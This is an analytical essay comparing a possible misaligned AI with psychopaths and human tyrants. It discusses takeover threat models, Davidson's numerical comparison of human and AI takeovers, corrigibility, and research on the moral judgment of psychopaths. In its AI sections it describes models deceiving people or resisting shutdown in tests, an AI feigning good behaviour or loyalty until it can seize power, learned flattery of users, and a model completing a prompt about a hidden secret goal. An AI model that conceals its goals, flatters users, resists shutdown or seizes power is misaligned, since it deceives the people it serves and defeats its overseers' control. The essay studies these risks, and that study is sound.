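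Money would be useful to both a human and a misaligned AI, but for different purposes. As Bostrom observes, people often accumulate wealth beyond their basic needs to gain status, friends, mates and influence, so they care what others think and have. The AI would want matter and energy to build with, and it might never have enough. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check that it had made 32, and to keep checking, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

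The AI might at first behave like an ambitious, charming careerist because people would control what it needed. Bostrom expects its behavior to change abruptly once it could do better without them. A psychopath who reached the top, by contrast, would probably still want other people's attention.

When Yudkowsky put these arguments to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but called this a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature or group is automatically nice. One of his readers replied that people tend to be nice within their own groups because they depend on one another, and that an AI that did not depend on us would lack this incentive. Another quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in each other, much as humans mostly leave ants alone. But humans destroy ants' nests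 when they want to build on the land, and an AI would have a further reason not to ignore us if we could switch it off. Bostrom's own qualification is more reassuring. An AI might not find unlimited expansion worthwhile if it faced rivals of similar power or could not easily gather and use resources.

### Why a tyrant might keep people alive

The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that a human who used AI to take over the world might be worse than an AI that did so. In an online discussion of his essay, one participant defended the human, arguing that apart from physical needs, most human desires are about other people. We want someone's unconditional love, or to prove something to our rivals. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower in fear needs other people to exist. This gives almost any human ruler a reason not to let humanity die out, and as long as people exist, their situation might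 improve.

The dark traits mostly fit this argument. Narcissists need admirers, sadists need victims, and people who live by manipulation need someone to manipulate. The argument does not show that the admirers, victims or manipulated people would be treated well.

Another participant replied that past tyrants always needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler protected his inner circle for this reason. A ruler with advanced AI would not need that cooperation, the participant argued, and could replace human companions with artificial ones that were funnier, more attractive, harder working and smarter. The first participant guessed that most people desire human company too deeply to accept the substitute.

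There is no direct evidence, because nobody has ever had such power. The answer probably depends on what the tyrant wants. Artificial admirers might satisfy someone who enjoys feeling admired, but not someone who wants to humiliate particular real people and knows that the ones in front of him are imitations. So the argument is some reassurance about human tyrants, though perhaps not about all of them. It is no reassurance about the paperclip maximizer, which would have no use for people, real or artificial, once they stopped helping it make paperclips.

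### Would an AI trained on human text be so strange?

Most of these arguments are older than today's language models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks pretraining on human text makes humanlike goals more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but left us wanting food, friendship and love. Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in its training, so later training can build on those concepts.

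Carlsmith also notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons we can recognize, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in power. When he wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, explains this by proposing that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from stories. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character that users meet. The model also appears to represent the Assistant internally with the same concepts that it uses for other characters. This weakens the analogy with the bloodless robot arm, because a language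 model, though it has no body, may use much the same machinery to portray itself as to portray a person in pain.

Some of the evidence is comic. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Training another model to use archaic bird names led it to write that the United States has 38 states. The trainers did not intend this, but it makes sense if the model inferred that the Assistant was a 19th-century character.

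A language model has even played the paperclip maximizer as a character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, and think the model took it from stories about dangerous AI.

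Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but in *If AIs are trained on human data* they say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, who are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than the complete works of Shakespeare but will still fail. Their main reason is that many different motives can produce the same behavior during training, and these motives would lead to different behavior in a new situation. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up wanting approving looks or bright colors.

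This has already happened with flattery. Developers often reinforced replies that users liked. According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, chatbots learned to please users rather than help them, and some kept flattering users who were losing touch with reality. The paper compares this to our taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads us to junk food.

The case shows that training can produce a goal that developers did not want, but not that the goal will be alien, since people flatter each other too. A better example of strangeness is an image-recognition system that was meant to identify tumors but learned to identify rulers, because they often appeared in photographs of tumors. No doctor would make this mistake. However, unlike a language model, that system had never learned from human writing what a tumor is.

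Familiar goals can also lead to strange results. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticizes the assumption that an AI would be obsessed with one narrow goal, and says that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. Suppose an AI values a paperclip at 1 point and a staple at 2, and that a paperclip takes 1 gram of steel and a staple half a gram. Each gram is worth 1 point as a paperclip and 4 points as staples, so the AI makes only staples. If it had a hundred more goals of this kind, all of the steel would still go to whichever gave the most points per gram.

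The result is different if each goal matters less the more it has been satisfied. The AI would then divide its resources among its goals, and if one of them was that people should flourish, even a tiny share of a very large supply might be enough for us. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have that goal. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they call caring about us in the right way "a narrow target". Byrnes's system that drugs people to make them happy, for example, would miss that target.

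Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in an AI that pursued them without limit. He argues that developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that these refusals may be reliable even if the motives behind them are odd. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, and many are still dependable enough to use. But he expects some strangeness to remain in more capable models, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on odd motives in an AI smarter than humans.

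We do not yet know whether the Assistant character accounts for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing possibilities. The underlying network might run the character the way an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. A misaligned AI would then probably resemble someone in its training text, who could well be a psychopath. Or the network might be like an alien actor that plays the character for reasons we cannot see, in which case the character's personality would be a poor guide to what the AI wants.

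Reinforcement learning could also move models from the first case toward the second, as developers train them for longer on tasks that reward only the result. One sign of this would be a model that persistently pursued a goal that no instruction had suggested and that made no sense for any human or fictional character. Researchers might not recognize such a goal, because they would tend to look for motives they already understand.

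## The case that the worst humans would be worse than a misaligned AI

An AI that cared nothing for people would not want to torture them, but some humans enjoy hurting others, and an obedient AI could give one of them power over everybody else. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about a future AI capable of overpowering humanity. If it is misaligned, it may do so for its own purposes. If it is aligned, in the narrow sense that it tries to do what its users want, they could use it to take over, and plausibly no human deserves that much trust. A would-be dictator needs an aligned AI, because one with other aims would not reliably carry out the plan.

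Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, the institute where he works, compares how bad the two outcomes would be if they happened, leaving aside how likely each is. Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he holds this view loosely. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong thought his arguments pointed the other way.

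### Better behavior on average

Davidson begins by observing that people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 were patient, honest and kind. He thinks the difference comes from the rewards that shaped each. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. People still benefit from selfishness during their own lives, since nobody can watch them constantly or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor a model throughout its training and try to reinforce only good behavior, and they can put far more effort into this than any parent could.

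Davidson accepts that as models surpass humans, training may increasingly reward them for making their work seem better than it is. He hopes overseers can keep up by starting with AI at about the human level and working upward.

Readers disputed the comparison's assumptions about both humans and AI. One reader cited the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People often offer an even split, which the reader took as evidence that evolution did not simply make us as selfish as possible, although another reader pointed out that offers vary between cultures. AI may also behave well because of reputation, which has little to do with character. A restaurant chain often treats customers better than a single owner does because it has more reputation to lose. Davidson thought this difference was massive, since one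 model's misconduct reflects on millions of copies. But a company's reputation would no longer restrain an AI that had already taken over.

### The human and the AI that would actually seize power

Because most people would never try to rule the world, Davidson compares AIs that would seize power with humans who would, not with the average person. He draws two bell curves along a scale from evil to saintly. The human curve is narrow because we know roughly what people want. The AI curve has a better average but is much wider, because we know far less about what future systems will value. A line near the evil end marks how bad a human's or an AI's values must be before they seize power. Among those beyond the line, AIs can be worse on average than humans because their curve is wider.

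An invented example shows how this works. Nobody knows the real inputs, so the numbers below illustrate the logic and estimate nothing. Score values so that higher is better. Let human scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Let AI scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and suppose that only those who score below −2 take over. The average score below a cut-off *c* is:

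mean below *c* = μ − σ × φ(*a*) / Φ(*a*), where *a* = (*c* − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) is the share of the curve to the left of *a*.

- Humans: *a* = −2, and the mean is 0 − 1 × 0.0540 / 0.0228 = −2.37.
- AIs: *a* = −1.5, and the mean is 1 − 2 × 0.1295 / 0.0668 = −2.88.

Although AIs are better than humans on average, the AI that takes over is worse than the human who does. A larger share of AIs would also fall below the line, 6.7% compared with 2.3% of humans.

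The result depends heavily on the shape of the human curve. Davidson suspects that it has a long tail at the evil end, and that someone who seized power would probably be a self-obsessed person with dark triad traits. Suppose, then, that 5% of humans belong to a second group with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1. About 97.7% of this group falls below the line, so it supplies most of the humans who take over:

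share from the second group = (0.05 × 0.977) / (0.05 × 0.977 + 0.95 × 0.0228) = 69%

The members of this group who take over have an average score of −4.06. The average for all humans who take over is 0.69 × (−4.06) + 0.31 × (−2.37), or about −3.54, which is worse than the AI's. The two would be equal if the group were much smaller, at about 1% of humanity.

This version assumes that bad values separate people who seize power from everyone else. Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that reaching the top of an autocracy selects mostly for competence. On this view, much of the behavior that makes autocrats look evil, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, is what any ruler would have to do to stay in office.

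A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the figure might be 10% among people who end up with absolute power. If only 10% of the humans who took over in the example came from the second group, the humans' average would be −2.54, and the AI would again be worse than the humans.

Other readers argued about why cruel people might reach the top more often. One suggested that kind people fall behind because anyone seeking power must repeatedly choose between hurting someone and giving up an opportunity. Another answered that being willing to hurt people is different from enjoying it. Baseball players have to run, but loving to run gives them little advantage, and people who love it may well choose another sport. Someone who enjoys a rival's loss may also waste effort on causing it and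 get a reputation that drives allies away. The same reader still found it plausible that sadists seek powerful positions because of what they can do there.

### Weak restraint or bad values?

Davidson considers the line in his graph slightly misleading. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends partly on their long-term goals, but more on whether they respect the law and other people's property and freedom. An agent with admirable goals but without this respect would also want to take over, because power would help it do good.

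The relevant kind of restraint for an AI is corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct and control it. If an AI took over, we would know that its corrigibility training had failed. Its training in good values would probably also have gone worse than hoped, but it might have partly succeeded, because corrigibility may be harder to instill for reasons that do not apply to values.

The example can include this. Suppose each AI also has a restraint score, and those at least 1.5 standard deviations below average take over. Their average restraint is 1.94 standard deviations below the mean. If restraint and values have a correlation ρ of 0.3, then:

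average values = μ + ρ × σ × (−1.94) = 1 + 0.3 × 2 × (−1.94) = −0.16

An AI selected in this way would have slightly worse values than an average person. Applying the same rule to the original, single group of humans gives 0 + 0.3 × 1 × (−1.94) = −0.58, so the AI is better than the human who takes over. The AI remains better as long as the correlation is below about 0.52 for both AIs and humans. With a higher correlation, the wider spread of AI values again makes the AI worse.

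So if AIs have better values than humans on average, the AIs that seize power could still have better values than the humans who do, as long as weak restraint has little correlation with bad values. Nobody can measure that correlation for an AI capable of taking over the world, because no such AI exists. Davidson is relatively hopeful partly because he expects an AI to have goals that humans would recognize and mostly approve of, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute.

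### What the human might do with the world

Davidson's main reason for fearing a human more is that people sometimes do terrible things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would not, and developers will try not to reward such motives in training. One of his readers argued from instrumental convergence that making people suffer, unlike gaining power, does not help with most goals, so most misaligned AIs would have no lasting interest in it. The reader added that humans hurt one another over religion, envy, justice and tradition, and find reasons to approve of it afterward.

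People are also more likely than a misaligned AI to make enormous mistakes. If two rulers each publicly commit to war unless the other backs down, they may end up in a war neither wanted. Davidson expects an AI able to seize the world to handle threats and commitments better, and calls this "a very big deal". He concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice would do equally well.

Callous people often harm others to get something, however, and a world leader with amazing technology and plenty of everything would have less need to. Habryka develops this idea using a person's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what the person would want after learning any facts they wished and making themselves smarter and wiser. Habryka guesses that even most dictators would then want a world full of happy, recognizably human lives, since they have friends and people they love, and probably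 do not enjoy faking elections for its own sake.

A ruler might still want revenge. Habryka answers that the ruler could torture an enemy forever on Earth while the rest of the universe flourished. For the harm to outweigh the good, the ruler would have to create trillions of new people to torture, which would take an unusual and fanatical mind. Habryka thinks that wanting to torture people for its own sake is extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states.

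Many readers disagreed. Some people enjoy terrorizing others more than they enjoy admiration, so they might deliberately include victims in their ideal world. One reader argued that obsessive hatred may also have no natural limit. If someone hates Bob and his pain is already as great as it can be, the only way left to hurt him more is to make another Bob. Habryka replied that this looks like a dysfunctional loop that a person would drop on reflection. The reader answered that the hatred might guide the reflection, since the person would see that letting go of it would spare Bob. Another reader imagined a selfish ruler who hoarded the universe's resources to prolong their own life and kept only a small court of subjects, leaving no flourishing elsewhere to outweigh the terror.

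A dictator also seems unlikely to reflect at all. Even if a competent ruler with centuries to spare eventually chose to become more intelligent, as Habryka expects, they could become much better at getting what they want without ever asking whether they should want it.

*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) debates whether absolute power would improve a ruler. Seth Herd argues that most people wish others well more than they wish them harm, and that fear and competition bring out the worst in them. On this view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have little to fear and could become kinder over time. Herd estimates a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome under the individuals most likely to gain control, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

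The other debater, who writes as cousin_it, thinks abuse depends mainly on how much more power the ruler has than the ruled, and interprets history that way. Rulers like advisers who agree with them, so they would probably choose an AI that agreed with them too. Such an AI would let a ruler withdraw into a private world where other people seemed less real. A reader of the debate compared the ruler to a three-year-old who might not mature much, because they get anything they request and never face a difficulty unless they ask for one.

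Herd's argument is more convincing about cruelty that comes from fear than about cruelty that a person enjoys. Herd agrees that secure power would not reform someone extremely sadistic or lacking in empathy. In the numerical example, secure power might raise the scores of the larger group of humans but leave the second group's scores unchanged.

### Extinction and the chance of recovery

Critics of Davidson's view often reply that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone. Few people want human extinction, while many goals an AI might have would lead to it as a side effect. Davidson considers the possibility that some humans would not mind extinction either, but it seems reasonable to think that most would.

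Extinction also rules out recovery, whereas a human ruler can die, change their mind or come to care about someone. Davidson questioned this, since a ruler would presumably ask a superintelligent AI how to cement their power. The reader who raised the point agreed, and added that the AI might even make the ruler immortal, but still thought a human would be easier to influence or outlive than an AI. The disagreement is about how quickly a new ruler would follow such advice. If the ruler waited a few years, people would have some chance to escape, but if the ruler acted on the first day, their rule could be as permanent as an AI's.

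A human tyrant who wanted to live as long as physics allows could send out self-replicating probes to collect all the matter within reach, leaving nothing for anyone else. Another reader thought most of the universe would be fairly safe from a human tyrant, because even terrible people seldom have strong preferences about other galaxies, but this may underestimate how selfish a tyrant could be.

Whether extinction is the worst outcome depends on how much weight we give to suffering. Suppose, for simplicity, that a good future is worth 1 and that an AI takeover leads to extinction, which is worth 0. A human takeover leads to the good future, except for a chance *q* of a horrible one worth −*k*. Its expected value is (1 − *q*) − *qk*, which is positive if *k* is less than (1 − *q*) / *q*. At the top of Herd's range, where *q* is 10%, the human takeover is preferable unless the horrible future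 is more than 9 times as bad as the good one is good. If *q* is 1%, the limit is 99 times. One of Habryka's critics would reject any such limit, and would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible.

The value of 0 for the AI's future is also an assumption. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) traces it to the stereotype of the paperclip maximizer and argues that it needs proof. Anyone claiming that an unaligned AI's future would be worth less than an aligned AI's would have to show, for example, that unaligned systems are less likely to be conscious or to want to create other conscious beings. Even if the AI's future had value, the people who died would not benefit from it.

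### Would today's good behavior last?

Much of Davidson's optimism comes from models that developers trained mainly to be helpful, honest and harmless. He warns against assuming that future models will be similar. Developers were running out of internet text, and he expected them to train future agents largely on games, programming and research tasks that software can mark. He imagines that this training would lead an AI, for example, to seek progress minute by minute, worry when a task is late, and avoid anything that is not strictly necessary. Such an AI might fill the future with efficient activity that hardly benefits anyone.

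Davidson still expects some of the kindness to survive, because developers would presumably keep some training in good conduct. He thinks an AI counselor might keep more of it than an AI that manages warehouses. Developers could also train a programming model in a simulated company, instead of having it work alone for an automatic score, and occasionally grade how well it treats its colleagues and customers.

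One LessWrong reader thought Davidson's view would be right if developers relied on pretraining and a little human feedback, but did not expect them to. Another replied that the training data shapes a model's values even under heavy reinforcement learning, so developers could keep control by choosing the data carefully. This is easier when people can judge whether an answer was honest than when only a program checks the result.

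Another objection is that models behave well because they have little to gain from behaving badly. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemma games, in which each player does better by betraying the other, while people cooperated in about 37%. But the model could not win or lose real money, and would have had no use for it anyway.

The problem gets worse with a more capable AI, which would have reason to behave well in training whatever its goals were. Suppose we start out 30% confident that such an AI has good goals. Good and bad versions would act alike, so we should still be 30% confident after watching it behave perfectly. The reader who raised this objection expects the goals of any AI capable of takeover to be close to random. If so, we would learn little from a takeover.

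This objection is to the assumption that AIs are better than humans on average. If the AI mean in the example were lowered from 1 to 0, the human mean, the AI with weak restraint would be at −1.16 and the human at −0.58.

Another critic compared Claude to a covert narcissist, who acts kindly to be liked but does not care about anyone. Davidson asked whether Claude would then stop being nice if it knew it had complete power over someone. He thought it would stay nice, which suggests that the kindness is real. The critic then compared Claude instead to an alien who has landed on Earth and realized that humans will kill it unless it is friendly. Another reader pointed out that if this comparison is right, a current model should drop the act once researchers convince it that it rules the world. The critic doubted that the current Claude would, and was worried instead about far more capable successors.

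Such a test would therefore give some evidence about current models, but it could not be conclusive about a system clever enough to recognize a test, which is the kind most likely to succeed in taking over.

### When one takeover leads to the other

Davidson's ranking of the outcomes matters in practice because efforts to prevent one kind of takeover might make the other more likely. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, he placed AI-enabled coups second to AI takeover in overall importance, but he thought additional work on coups would do more good because fewer people were working on them.

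Davidson went further in *AI-enabled coups*, a post about a report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. He said work to prevent coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader objected that preventing coups might then be a mistake. If a human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed all of it, a coup that ruled out any later AI takeover would be better than no coup whenever the chance of AI takeover was above 10%.

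The calculation assumes that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. One reply was that a coup might make a takeover more likely. Most people would oppose the coup, so its leader could not use them to supervise the AI and would have to trust it with everything. If the AI then handed power back to the leader, it was probably well aligned already, and a takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. Davidson added that many precautions help against both coups and AI takeovers. For instance, an audit for secret loyalty to a company's chief executive might also find goals that nobody intended.

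Human and AI takeovers could also be hard to tell apart. Davidson describes a president who believes military AI is loyal and uses it to seize control of a country. If the AI only appeared loyal, the president would have carried out much of an AI takeover. The AI might keep the president in office for years, while a human leader was useful in dealing with other countries, and the president could believe throughout that the coup had succeeded.

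## Whether psychopaths lack moral knowledge or moral motivation

People who expect a misaligned AI to resemble a psychopath, as in Nerantzi's analogy, assume that a mind can understand right and wrong without caring about them. If psychopaths know that cruelty is wrong but don't care, then such minds exist, and we should not expect an AI to become good just by learning what goodness is. But if psychopaths don't really understand morality, they are not examples of such minds, and we could still hope that an AI with an excellent grasp of ethics would behave well because of it.

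In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the belief that psychopaths lack moral understanding back to the 18th century. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis, compared psychopaths to colorblind people. A colorblind driver can learn that the top traffic light means stop, and Cleckley thought a psychopath learns in much the same way to say that stealing is wrong. Later experiments produced mixed results. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe them as a puzzle, because psychopaths' moral knowledge looked normal while their behavior was not.

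### Moral rules and conventions

Children as young as three think some rules hold even when an authority lifts them. They say pupils may talk in class if the teacher allows it, but may not hit each other even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral.

In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair tested whether adult psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventions, and philosophers have often cited the result as evidence of moral blindness. As Sackris describes the study, the psychopaths were 10 white men in a treatment facility. Blair expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they treated conventions as moral rules, saying that breaking even a harmless convention would be wrong whatever the authorities allowed. Only six of the ten failed to draw the distinction in the usual way.

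One explanation is that people who feel nothing for a victim cannot see why hitting differs from talking out of turn. Sackris suggests a simpler one, that men in a psychiatric institution have good reason to seem strict about every rule.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) had 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs. They told the offenders that half the acts belonged in each group, so nobody could look virtuous by calling every act a moral wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but his IQ and his scores on some individual facets of psychopathy did.

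*Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper, objects that telling people how many acts belong in each group makes the task easier. Someone with a poor grasp of the distinction could rank the acts by how strongly people condemn them and draw a line in the middle. It also points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, and that offenders with higher scores on the affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, did worse. Some psychopaths may have worked out answers that other people find obvious, but the role of intelligence does not show this, because clever people do better on most tests.

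Sackris writes that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. That is a little too strong, because one of the studies he lists used moral dilemmas instead of Blair's task.

### Judging and choosing

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* compared 14 psychopaths in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. A stress test raised levels of the hormone cortisol in both comparison groups but not in the psychopaths, which fits their reputation for shallow emotion. Each man then read 21 dilemmas about harming one person for some benefit, usually saving others. In seven the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. In 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

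All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

The data do not fully support either half of that conclusion. The men were asked "Would you do it?", which is a question about choice. People who knew an act was wrong and did not care should have said yes more often than others, but the psychopaths did not clearly do so. The sample was also too small to rule out a real difference. On a separate questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing, the psychopaths averaged 276 points and the healthy men 286. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the true gap could plausibly range from 34 points in the healthy men's favor to 14 points in the psychopaths' favor. A 34-point gap would be a substantial deficit,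 equal to three quarters of a standard deviation.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both questions. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. This is much closer to knowing and not caring, although few students have traits as strong as the men in the Dutch hospital. Hauser and colleagues later drew the same distinction in a study of offenders. The total PCL-R score was not meaningfully related to the offenders' moral decisions, but its separate facets were related to them in different ways.

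### How large is the difference in moral judgment?

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) provides the best overall estimate of the relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment. It combined 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 2% (0.14²) of the variation in people's answers. If we picked two people at random, the more psychopathic one would have about a 54% chance of giving the more unusual answers, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

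Even this may be an overestimate, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67.

For the dilemmas, where the correlation was 0.16, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a deficit. Many utilitarian philosophers would also make that choice, so an unusual answer doesn't necessarily show a lack of moral knowledge.

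Other studies in the analysis looked at people's reasons. For example, participants consider whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank the considerations that matter most. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg regarded fear of punishment as a primitive reason and universal principles, such as the value of human life, as an advanced one. The correlation between psychopathy and moral reasoning in these studies was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Some individual measures did show a difference, including one on which more psychopathic people appealed less to universal principles, with a correlation of −0.22.

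Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) found similar results in a follow-up with 191 undergraduates, *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*. Selfish and manipulative students relied somewhat less on advanced reasons (a correlation of −0.29), even after the researchers adjusted for verbal intelligence. Only one of the ten correlations between psychopathic traits and answers to the dilemmas was significant, and it was weak.

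### What a "yes" to the trolley problem means

A person may agree to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others because they think five lives matter more than one, because they give little weight to the rule against killing, or because they generally prefer acting to standing by. The trolley problem therefore cannot by itself test some psychologists' suggestion that psychopaths are unusually rational about dilemmas because they count lives while everyone else recoils.

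The CNI model separates these possibilities. It treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the consequences settle it. If they do not, a moral norm settles it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability *I* and action otherwise. In the standard dilemma, where the norm forbids an act that would save more lives, the chance of a "yes" is:

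P(yes) = *C* + (1 − *C*) × (1 − *N*) × (1 − *I*)

Suppose that *C* is 0.2 and that *N* and *I* are both 0.5. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40%. Lowering *N* to 0.25 raises it to 50%, but so does lowering *I* to 0.25 or raising *C* to one third. To tell these changes apart, researchers add versions in which the act does more harm than good, and versions in which a norm requires the act instead of forbidding it.

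*Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* (Luke et al., 2021) applied the model to 443 people. Those with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms, but had no reliable tendency to give more weight to consequences or to prefer action. So the study does not support the view that psychopaths coolly calculate the greater good. The weaker respect for norms was specific to the interpersonal and affective traits.

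Someone who gives a norm little weight may still not know how seriously other people take it. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that examined this in American online workers. The researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed only in their knowledge of society's standards, psychopathic traits should have had the same relationship with both kinds of answer. The results suggested that knowledge and personal standards both played a part, which counts somewhat against treating knowing and caring as fully separate. However, people often assume that others share their values, so a person who does not mind an act may guess too readily that society does not mind it either.

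### Evidence about caring

Researchers have found larger differences when they ask people what matters to them. Marshall and colleagues separately analyzed six studies that asked participants which considerations were relevant to whether an act is wrong. More psychopathic people gave less weight to whether anyone suffered, with a correlation of −0.26, and somewhat less to fairness, purity and respect for authority. The link with loyalty was too weak to be statistically significant.

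In *Moral identity in psychopathy*, Glenn, Koleva and colleagues (2010) studied how central morality is to people's sense of who they are. They asked 204 online volunteers how much it mattered to them to have traits such as being caring and fair. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found that people one standard deviation higher in psychopathy scored, on average, 0.55 standard deviations lower in moral identity. On another measure, more psychopathic people cared less about being honest or generous, but about as much as anyone else about being funny, logical or athletic. A second study, with 214 volunteers, found that the link between psychopathy and weaker moral identity did not depend on how people answered moral dilemmas.

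This looks like a deficit in caring that leaves judgment mostly intact, but the comparison exaggerates the contrast because the psychopathy and identity questionnaires overlap. Someone who has just agreed with several callous statements about themselves is unlikely to say that being caring is an important part of who they are. Trolley dilemmas have much less in common with either questionnaire.

### Do psychopaths read other people well?

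Psychopaths are also popularly thought to be unusually good at reading people. If so, cognitive empathy would be another kind of understanding that can exist without concern. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, which combined 42 studies of 7,463 people in total. Theory of mind largely overlaps with cognitive empathy. In one common test, participants look at photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's state of mind. In another, they must notice when a character in a story has said something tactless.

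More psychopathic people were slightly worse at inferring other people's mental states (a correlation of −0.126). The correlation was similar for thoughts and beliefs (−0.146) and for feelings (−0.118). Interpersonal and affective traits, which include charm and manipulation, were associated with worse performance than impulsive and antisocial traits were.

The effect is small. The more psychopathic of two randomly chosen people would still do better on such a test about 46% of the time, and the impairment in schizophrenia is roughly four times as large. Some psychopaths may read others extremely well, but there is no sign that psychopaths in general have a talent for it. Song and colleagues suggest that some psychopaths manipulate people through crude flattery and guesswork, without really understanding them. A swindler can succeed with little insight into any one person by approaching enough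 people.

### Two explanations of the missing concern

Blair's explanation starts in childhood. When a small child hits another, the victim cries, and most children find this unpleasant to see. After enough such experiences, the thought of hurting someone becomes unpleasant too. A child who is less troubled by others' distress learns this aversion poorly, even if they can tell that the other child is upset.

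Blair and colleagues tested part of this account in 1997 by measuring how much 18 psychopathic men sweated as they looked at pictures. All had been convicted of murder or manslaughter. They responded less than other men to crying faces, but about as much to a coiled snake, a shark's mouth or an angry face. This suggests that they could feel alarm for themselves but responded less to someone else's distress. However, psychopathic people also have some trouble recognizing emotions in general, which is a problem for the account. An earlier meta-analysis, which Song and colleagues cite, found that the difficulty was not specific to fear or sadness, the emotions most relevant to a victim's distress.

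The psychologist Joseph Newman attributed the problem to attention. He argued that once psychopaths are pursuing a goal, they fail to take in anything that is not part of it. A thief intent on a handbag may hardly notice the owner's frightened face. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that psychopathic offenders have a normal fear response when they are paying attention to the threat. If attention is the whole problem, psychopaths should also respond more normally to other people's pain when someone directs their attention to it.

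In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders who were watching films of hands touching each other lovingly, painfully or dismissively. At first, the men were simply watching, and brain regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves responded less than in a comparison group. Most of the differences between the groups shrank when the researchers then asked the men to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

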